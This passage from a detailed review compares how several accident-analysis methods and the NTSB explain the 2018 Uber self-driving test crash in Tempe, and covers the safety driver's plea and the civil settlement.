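| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know about the system | Serious near misses reportedly went unreviewed for several days |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Staff who thought the cars were unsafe could not halt testing |

The epistemic group adds the most to the other analyses. Macrae describes a "learning lag", in which a company's tests produce surprises faster than its staff can study them. An experienced manager at Uber had complained that the fleet was too large for the available staff to review its incidents. Uber had also reportedly disbanded a small group of drivers who tested the cars in especially difficult situations. It paid the engineers who built its simulator less than their colleagues, and the simulator did not always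 work with the driving software.

A control structure can miss this problem. The diagram might show an arrow from the test cars to the engineers, and the data might arrive, but the feedback is useless if nobody has time to look at it. Macrae proposes limiting testing to what the organisation can learn from. The manager had given similar advice a few days before the crash: "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

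Macrae also looks at how the patterns reinforced each other. In 2016, Uber's then chief executive said that if the company was not among the first to market with driverless cars, "Uber is no longer a thing". Uber ATG reportedly aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. Macrae connects this fear for the company's survival with its interest in miles driven, and both with the decision to put one person in each car instead of two. He qualifies these links with words like "reportedly" and "appear". This caution is justified because Uber denied that cost was behind the staffing decision, and the evidence for its managers' motives comes mostly from the press.

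The categories overlap a good deal. For example, "failure cascades" and "capability constraints" both include the fact that the ADS would not brake hard before an unavoidable collision. The number of patterns in a group is therefore a poor measure of how much that kind of risk contributed to the crash.

Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from a single case, but suggests that it applies more widely. One of his examples is a hospital program that rated pneumonia patients as lower risk if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma had done better in the past only because the hospital always sent them straight to intensive care. Macrae sees this as "hazard masking", the same pattern he sees in the ADS's loss of Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. The comparison is helpful, but he picked examples that fit the framework, so they do not test it.

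### MORT's chart of safeguards

The Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT), which dates from 1973, is a ready-made chart of questions for investigating accidents. It treats an accident as harmful energy reaching a person because the barriers between them were inadequate. The chart branches into increasingly specific questions about the barriers and the management behind them. The analyst rates each safeguard as adequate or "less than adequate".

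Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, applied MORT to the NTSB's final report and other public material. He wrote the study for a working group of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). These are the main questions and his answers:

- **What was the harmful energy, and what controlled it?** The energy was that of the moving car. Control depended on the safety driver's attention, because Uber ATG did not intend the ADS to brake in an emergency like this one.
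- **Who was exposed to it?** Herzberg and the safety driver. Appicharla counts Herzberg's crossing as an unsafe act, since she did not have the right of way.
- **Which barriers were inadequate?** He lists eight, from federal policy and Arizona's oversight to Uber ATG's software processes and its monitoring of drivers.
- **Was the response after the crash adequate?** Yes, the emergency services arrived promptly and did their job.
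- **What was wrong with the management of risk?** Among other things, federal regulators left companies to assess themselves. Appicharla compares this with the US aviation regulator's practice of letting Boeing certify parts of its own work.

A fixed chart makes it harder to forget a safeguard. It also led Appicharla to his most useful observation about technical knowledge, which is that the NTSB did not investigate the machine-learning software behind the wrong classifications. In its final report, the NTSB does not say whether the software's training examples included too few people like Herzberg, or why the classification kept changing. These questions matter because the wrong classifications led to most of the ADS's errors before the last 1.2 seconds.

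Other parts of the study have weaker support. Appicharla writes that Uber ATG had not prepared a concept of operations, a document that sets out how an organisation intends to use a system. His source is an international standard that defines such documents, so it is not evidence of whether Uber ATG wrote one.

He also attributes many of the inadequate safeguards to biases in judgement. For instance, he thinks state testing rules differ because of "omission bias" among policymakers, who overlooked what did not come easily to mind. But his was a desk study, and the NTSB's report contains little about how these people reasoned. Legislators might leave something out because they forgot it, disagreed with it, or wanted to attract companies, which Arizona's officials had openly given as a reason.

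Appicharla returned to the crash in a 2025 paper for the European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL), this time to draw nine lessons for driverless trains. One concerns an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. At Tempe, the safety driver was responsible for the emergencies that the software handled worst.

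Another lesson is to learn from earlier accidents. Appicharla notes that the NTSB found inattention and overreliance on automation behind two crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in May 2016 and in California in January 2018. Uber ATG could have learned from the Florida investigation, which the NTSB completed in 2017. The California crash happened only two months before Herzberg's death, so its investigation was not finished in time to help.

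He also warns that a long period without serious accidents can give managers a false sense of security, as Uber ATG's many runs of the test route might have done.

### Ryan et al.'s map of responsibilities

CAST leaves questions of guilt to others, but Ryan et al., a group of computer scientists and a lawyer at the University of York, include them. They start from a simple formula: actor A is responsible for occurrence O. An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. They distinguish four senses of "responsible":

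- **Role responsibility** is having a task or duty, such as the safety driver's duty to watch the road.
- **Causal responsibility** is having helped to bring something about. Software can have this kind.
- **Legal responsibility** is being liable to punishment or to pay compensation.
- **Moral responsibility** is deserving blame or praise. Ryan et al. separate being held to account by others from having caused something voluntarily.

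They drew one diagram of who had which task before the crash and a second of what went wrong. To find the failures, they checked each task against a list of guidewords, including "missing", "late", "insufficient", "overloaded" and "misassigned". Engineers have long used such words to find hazards in industrial processes. For example, "too much" might prompt them to ask what happens if someone adds too much of a chemical. In the second diagram, the ADS's task of warning of a collision becomes "late", and Uber ATG's task of analysing testing risks becomes "insufficient".

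Ryan et al. also list eight findings about the crash, with the legal outcome of each. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Four of the other findings are that Uber ATG contributed to the crash by doing little to monitor drivers' attention, analysing risk inadequately, deactivating Volvo's AEB and lacking a safety culture. Ryan et al. give the legal outcome of all four as "not tested". Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Ryan et al. regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to establish who is liable in such cases.

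Their list therefore shows that far more parties contributed to the crash than answered for it in court. They worry about operators becoming a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for decisions made by a system they did not design and may not understand. This describes only part of what happened at Tempe, since the driver was also responsible for her own decision to stream a television show.

The list also distinguishes duties that were neglected from duties that nobody had imposed. Ryan et al.'s diagram gives Uber ATG the task of monitoring its drivers' attention, but they found no law or established practice that required the company to do so. This supports the case for new rules, because enforcing the existing ones more strictly would not have created this duty.

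Ryan et al.'s moral judgements are less convincing. They hold Uber ATG morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because staff may have been under too much pressure to act voluntarily. However, the diagram represents Uber ATG as a single actor. Pressure from managers might excuse the engineers, but not the company. To separate the managers' responsibility from the engineers', Ryan et al. would have needed to know who decided what, and they acknowledge that public documents do not name the individuals.

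They also acknowledge that they knew how the crash had happened when they drew the diagrams. To see whether the method works before an accident, they applied it to a program they are developing to predict complications of diabetes. Doing so led them to add several tasks, such as checking the quality of the training data. They cannot yet compare the method's predictions with a real accident.

### The missing alert in each analysis

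Action suppression delayed the ADS's alert to the safety driver by one second. Each method treats this fact differently.

| Method | How it treats the missing alert | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | Late feedback from the ADS, which left the driver with a false process model | Who should answer for it |
| Macrae's framework | "Invisible automation", an organisational risk, while the delay in braking is a structural and a technological one | That one rule produced both the silence and the delay |
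| MORT, as Appicharla applied it | An inadequate safeguard that resulted from the designers' bias | Uber's own reason, false alarms |
| Ryan et al.'s model | A warning that the ADS gave late, which contributed to the driver's late response | Action suppression |

The CAST entry describes what a full analysis would include. Stanton's diagram records only that the automation gave no warning.

The omission in Ryan et al.'s account affects their conclusion. They attribute the late warning to inadequate risk assessment and to software that lost track of Herzberg's path. Those problems explain why the ADS recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, but not why it then waited another second to tell the driver, a delay Uber ATG had chosen. A study of responsibility should show that decision separately in its diagram, along with the people who made it and the people who approved it.

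Appicharla recognises that the designers made a choice, and concludes that they overlooked the ironies of automation because the problem did not come easily to mind. It would be better to start from Uber ATG's own explanation, false alarms, and ask why the engineers delayed the alert as well as the brakes.

None of these methods includes a way to estimate how much the missing alert mattered. A rough calculation suggests that it made little difference to whether the car hit Herzberg. If the alert had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact and the driver had braked fully 0.7 seconds later, a very quick reaction, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph instead of 39. It would have reached her less than a tenth of a second later, giving her time to walk about half a foot farther. She needed another 2.1 feet to get clear, according to a police calculation that Macrae cites.

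A more typical response would have come too late even to reduce the speed. The driver had taken 3 seconds to respond to the earlier alert, and she looked up about a second before impact anyway. Ryan et al. are right that an earlier warning would have helped, but only if the system had recognized the danger sooner, because removing the one-second delay would not have been enough. They plan to extend their method to include the size of each contribution.

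### Agreement based on the same evidence

The analyses agree on the main failures. Uber ATG relied on one person's attention and seldom checked whether that person was attentive. The company switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking without an adequate replacement and had no proper system for managing the risks of testing. Public authorities required too little of the company.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it might appear, because the analysts all relied on the NTSB's investigation and some also used each other's work. Ryan et al. name Macrae's article as one of their main sources, and Appicharla's 2025 paper cites both Macrae and Stanton.

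The claim that staff worked under commercial pressure comes from news reports based on leaked documents and interviews with employees. Macrae cites those reports, and Ryan et al. cite Macrae. A reader who finds the claim in several academic papers could easily think that several researchers had established it. Macrae also cites a single news article for six of his 24 patterns. The article reports a warning from the manager who wanted fewer cars on the road. He was almost certainly Robbie Miller, whose figures are hard to reconcile with the NTSB's.

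An analysis can also repeat mistakes from its sources. Appicharla repeats the NTSB's misleading statement about the software and jaywalking pedestrians. Macrae, who also used the NTSB's more detailed report on the automation, correctly describes how the software handled these pedestrians.

Analysts using different methods drew similar conclusions from the same facts, so those conclusions are unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one method. But the methods share a bias. CAST, AcciMap and MORT all direct the analyst to look for failures in management, and CAST and AcciMap also require the analyst to examine government. An analyst who looks there with hindsight will nearly always find something that could have been better. In Appicharla's chart, for example, only one of the main questions, the one about the emergency services, was answered "adequate".

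## How the findings compare with the NTSB's

The NTSB also examined every level from the software to the federal government, but unlike the analysts, it had to state a probable cause.

### The probable cause and the findings behind it

The board's statement has three parts, in this order:

1. The probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.
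2. Uber ATG contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The board attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture.
3. Elaine Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and ADOT, the state's transportation department, by overseeing testing insufficiently.

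The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 requires the NTSB to determine probable causes and to evaluate how effectively government agencies promote transportation safety. Its task does not include assigning fault. Federal rules describe its investigations as fact-finding with "no formal issues and no adverse parties", and say they are not conducted to determine anyone's rights or liabilities. But the board's report on Tempe does not define "probable cause", and many readers will take "the failure of the vehicle operator" as blame.

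The board's 19 findings have a different emphasis. Eleven concern Uber ATG and its ADS, three concern government, two concern the driver's inattention, and one concerns Herzberg's crossing. The other two rule out factors such as mechanical defects and a slow emergency response. The board addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. Its probable-cause statement does not mention that the car detected Herzberg but did not slow down for her.

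The statement also leaves out NHTSA, the federal regulator, and ADOT is the only public authority among the contributing factors. However, the board's findings called NHTSA's process for safety self-assessments "inadequate", and the board addressed two of the six recommendations to the agency.

The NTSB does not explain why it singled out ADOT. The department had more direct power over Uber's tests, which it suspended after the crash. But the NTSB also writes that without a comprehensive NHTSA policy, states lack an effective tool for judging how safely a company tests. If so, the lack of a federal policy helps explain the state's weak oversight, and a control structure would show the connection. The choice is even odder because the governor's executive orders had not told ADOT to review tests like Uber's.

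### Landsberg's statement

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the report but filed his own statement on 25 November 2019, which the NTSB printed at the end of the report. He argues that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and so should not be called an accident. He says everything about the sequence of events was predictable except the exact time and place. His reasons are that the software was at an early stage, people monitor automation poorly, and nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

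Landsberg applies the idea of automation complacency to Uber ATG as well as to the driver. He writes that the company decided it no longer needed a second employee in the car because the tests were going so well and the new tablet made tagging easier. His account is closer to a CAST analysis than the board's statement, which mentions complacency only in drivers.

The evidence for complacency is mixed. Employees told Business Insider about steady reports of software problems, which should have made complacency harder. The managers' neglect of the cabin videos is a better example of it.

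He also holds Herzberg partly responsible. The methamphetamine in her blood was about ten times a therapeutic dose, and he thinks it probably impaired her judgement and her perception of danger. He accepts that some people will call this victim-blaming, but believes everyone has some responsibility for their own safety.

Landsberg is much more direct about NHTSA than the probable-cause statement is. He says the board "chastised" the agency for not giving the states definitive leadership, and recalls that another member, Jennifer Homendy, read NHTSA's mission statement aloud at the board's meeting. He concedes that encouraging innovation while preserving safety is hard, but he sees no reason to delay rules until the technology matures, because regulators can change them as it develops. He expects it to take a long time to mature, since engineers are still debugging aircraft software after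 some 70 years and he considers aircraft far easier to automate than cars.

His claim that the crash was predictable needs some care because he made it in hindsight. Uber ATG could have predicted that some of its drivers would look away and that its software would sometimes misjudge a pedestrian. Predicting that both would happen at once on a particular stretch of road would have been much harder, but the company did not need to predict that to keep Volvo's automatic braking switched on.

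### The findings side by side

The table compares Stanton's published CAST analysis with the board's final report.

| Issue | Stanton's CAST analysis | NTSB | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups against a collision | Uber's engineers disabled City Safety | Uber ATG switched off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them, and removed the second employee | Agree, but the NTSB found more losses |
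| Supervision of safety drivers | Training and procedures did not guard against phone use | Managers had cameras but rarely reviewed the video | Agree, but only the NTSB identified the missing feedback |
| Arizona | No regulations for testing | No application process focused on safety | Agree that state control was weak |
| The safety driver | Did not brake, one flaw among many | Probable cause | Differ in form |
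| Herzberg's crossing | Probably due to the median, the small sign and the darkness | Possibly due to drug use | Differ in explanation |
| Federal government | No regulations and no required risk assessment | NHTSA criticised in the findings but not named as a contributing factor | Agree, except in the NTSB's final statement |
| Tempe's brick median | Looked like a crossing | Described, but not in any finding | Only CAST treats it as a failure |
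| Volvo | Let Uber disable City Safety | No finding against Volvo | Only CAST treats it as a failure |
| The ADS's braking rules | Not included | Not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk | Only the NTSB |
| Safety management at Uber ATG | Not included | No safety plan, safety division or dedicated safety manager | Only the NTSB |
| Standards for road tests | SAE had none | SAE had published guidelines in 2015 | The NTSB corrects Stanton |
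| Pressure to show progress | Not included | No finding | Neither |

Stanton's analysis and the NTSB's agree that the loss of backups, weak supervision and limited state oversight matter most for preventing another crash. Stanton had found all three in some form without access to Uber's records, which supports using a method that requires the analyst to examine the company and regulators as well as the driver.

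The CAST findings and the NTSB's differ most in form. CAST does not rank causes, because the effect of one control depends on the others. A driver who looks away is less dangerous if Volvo's AEB is on, and a driver with a colleague in the next seat is less likely to look away for long. The NTSB recognises some of these connections in its findings, such as its conclusion that removing the second employee made the effects of poor supervision worse. Its probable-cause statement, however, lists the factors without connecting them.

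Each explanation of Herzberg's crossing covers something the other leaves out. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would slow down for her. It found a level of methamphetamine that strongly indicates impairment, and noted that she could have seen the headlights from 350 feet away. These findings may explain why she did not wait or get out of the way, but the brick path and the signs that faced away from her better explain why she crossed there. The board describes the path and signs in its account of the site but does not discuss them in its analysis of her actions.

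Stanton's entry on standards needs correcting because SAE published guidelines for testing automated vehicles on public roads in March 2015, three years before the crash. According to the NTSB, the guidelines set no performance criteria or test procedures but gave advice on training and supervising operators, choosing routes, and moving to more complex roads in stages. The NTSB does not say whether Uber ATG knew of the guidelines or, if it did, why it supervised its operators so loosely, so an analyst should ask both questions.

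Neither analysis considers Uber ATG's choice of vehicle. Green notes that sport utility vehicles are more likely than ordinary cars to kill the pedestrians they hit, because they are heavier and their flat fronts strike higher on the body. The studies he cites put the increase in risk at 50% to 340% after adjusting for impact speed. He accepts that Herzberg might have died anyway. Still, a company testing unproven software could have limited the harm from its mistakes by using a smaller car, and it would be useful to know whether anyone at Uber ATG suggested this.

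### What investigators could do that outside analysts could not

Stanton and his co-authors had a four-page preliminary report and news stories. The NTSB sent specialists in highways, vehicles, company operations, human performance and onboard recorders. They could:

- obtain the ADS data, the cabin video, and the driver's phone and streaming records
- interview the driver, other operators and Uber's staff
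- inspect the car and observe the crash site at night
- have Volvo and Uber ATG simulate how other systems would have responded
- ask Tempe to count pedestrians, and question Pennsylvania's officials about their rules

The NTSB's access let it answer questions that no outside analyst could have answered by reasoning about control. A CAST analyst, for example, would have known to ask why the car did not brake, but could not have worked out from news stories that Uber ATG had programmed a one-second delay.

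The board's access also depended on organisations with an interest in the result. Uber ATG, Volvo and ADOT were formal parties to the investigation, but the driver and NHTSA were not. Volvo and Uber ATG ran the two simulations of how the crash might have been avoided, each testing its own technology.

Being able to question Uber's staff did not ensure that the NTSB's investigators asked everything a CAST analyst would want to know. Their final report has little on what the engineers believed would protect a pedestrian while the ADS suppressed braking. Someone using CAST would have had to ask about this, ideally during the investigation, when the board could still question the engineers.

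### Whether the driver was the cause

The best argument for naming the driver in the NTSB's probable cause statement is that her main task was to watch the road, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber ATG had left her as the last protection against a collision, and she knowingly broke its ban on phones.

The board also has a legal duty to determine a cause, but it need not choose only one. In the Tempe report, the NTSB says that the probable cause of two earlier crashes involving partly automated cars "included" both inattention and overreliance on automation. It could have written a broader statement for Tempe too, for example that Uber ATG tested unreliable software while depending on one poorly supervised person, who was watching her phone, to prevent a collision.

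An attentive driver could have prevented the crash, but that does not single out the actual driver either. The simulations by Volvo and Uber ATG, despite their weaknesses, suggest that different decisions by Uber might also have prevented it.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green calls the board's conclusion "astonishing" because he agrees with almost everything else in its report. The board had explained at length that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation, and that Uber ATG had given the driver that job. He asks why the board then named her inattention as the cause and the company's decisions only as contributing factors.

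Green argues that transportation investigators usually call whatever happened last the "probable cause." He traces this to Jerome Lederer, an early aviation safety official, who treated the immediate cause as the probable cause and more remote ones as contributing factors. Green sees the same reasoning in NHTSA's figure that drivers are the critical reason for 94% of crashes. The figure counts crashes in which the driver had the last chance to prevent the collision, and NHTSA itself warns against reading the critical reason as the cause. Landsberg relies on a similar figure when he writes that driver error is involved in more than 90% of crashes.

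Green inferred the timing rule, which the board does not state. He notes that it fails to explain the ranking. Herzberg was still crossing when the car hit her, so her actions were as close in time to the crash as the driver's, but the board listed them as a contributing factor.

Green also blames common errors of reasoning. People tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. A video of the last few seconds strengthens this tendency because it shows a woman looking down, but not the months in which her employer removed her colleague and rarely checked on her.

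Some of his criticism is weaker. Green quotes the exclamation "Automation complacency!" as the board's answer to why the driver looked away, but it comes from Landsberg's separate statement. But the tension he describes is real, because the board does call her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" in its findings. Green also argues that Herzberg's behaviour was probably the major cause, because she had plenty of time to wait and could see the car more easily than its driver could see her. This moves the cause from one person at the scene to another, when by his own reasoning he should ask what made crossing there seem reasonable.

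The NTSB treats two expected failures differently, which supports Green's main point. It writes that software in development will make errors, so a company has to plan for them, and it leaves the software's errors out of the probable-cause statement. It also writes that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation, which means a company has to plan for inattention too. The board faults Uber ATG for not doing so, but still names the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

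The driver's ability to choose partly justifies this. Unlike software, she could decide to ignore a rule, and she streamed a show she knew she should not be watching. She is responsible for that choice, but it does not explain Herzberg's death better than the decisions that left nothing else to stop the car.

The ranking had little effect on what the board recommended, and not everyone took it as the main message. METRO Magazine blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" in its headline, and the NTSB wrote in its abstract that the investigation focused on that culture and on the need for testing rules.

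### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can absorb blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When such a system fails, the public and the courts may hold the nearest person responsible, even if that person had little control over how it behaved. This protects the technology and its designers. Elish opens with the Tempe crash, though she wrote before prosecutors had charged anyone.

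Her first detailed example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored problems with clogged filters and designers had given the operators misleading instruments. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to judging their actions apart from the conditions in which they worked.

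The Tempe driver resembles those operators in some ways. She received almost no warning, and she could not change the ADS's braking rules, switch Volvo's AEB back on while the ADS was driving, or decide to have a colleague in the car. Uber ATG's managers and engineers had made those three decisions.

The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to understand misleading instruments, whereas the Tempe driver could have seen the danger by watching the road, and she had a working brake pedal. Although she had the least say in how Uber designed its tests, in the last few seconds she controlled the car more than anyone else did. Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" therefore describes the driver's conduct poorly. It is more useful for asking why she was the only person to face criminal charges.

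### The criminal and civil cases

The Maricopa County Attorney's office, which would normally have handled the case, stepped aside at first because it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. Prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County reviewed the evidence instead. In March 2019 they found no basis for criminal charges against Uber and sent the question of charging the driver back to Maricopa County.

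Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings on how Uber ATG managed its tests, so the public learned of the decision before it knew most of what the company had done. The findings might not have changed the decision, since poor management is not necessarily a crime.

Maricopa County prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson of Reuters reports. The charge was a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. The charge came after the board's finding on the crash's probable cause, but the police had been investigating Vasquez since 2018, so the timing does not show that the finding led to the charge.

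The case never went to trial. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). ABC15 reports that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she met the conditions of her probation.

Vasquez told investigators that Herzberg came out of nowhere, according to court records cited in FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*. It may well have seemed that way to Vasquez, who looked up about a second before the impact.

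The plea established less than a homicide conviction would have, because endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. No jury considered whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time, or how far Uber ATG's decisions reduced Vasquez's responsibility. Green thinks that prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez at all, because some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg. That argument is weaker than his criticism of the NTSB's probable cause, because Vasquez created a serious risk by not watching the road, even if some attentive drivers would have hit Herzberg.

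Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, so no civil court ruled on the company's liability either. Even if the case had gone to trial, the family could not have used the NTSB's findings as evidence against Uber ATG.
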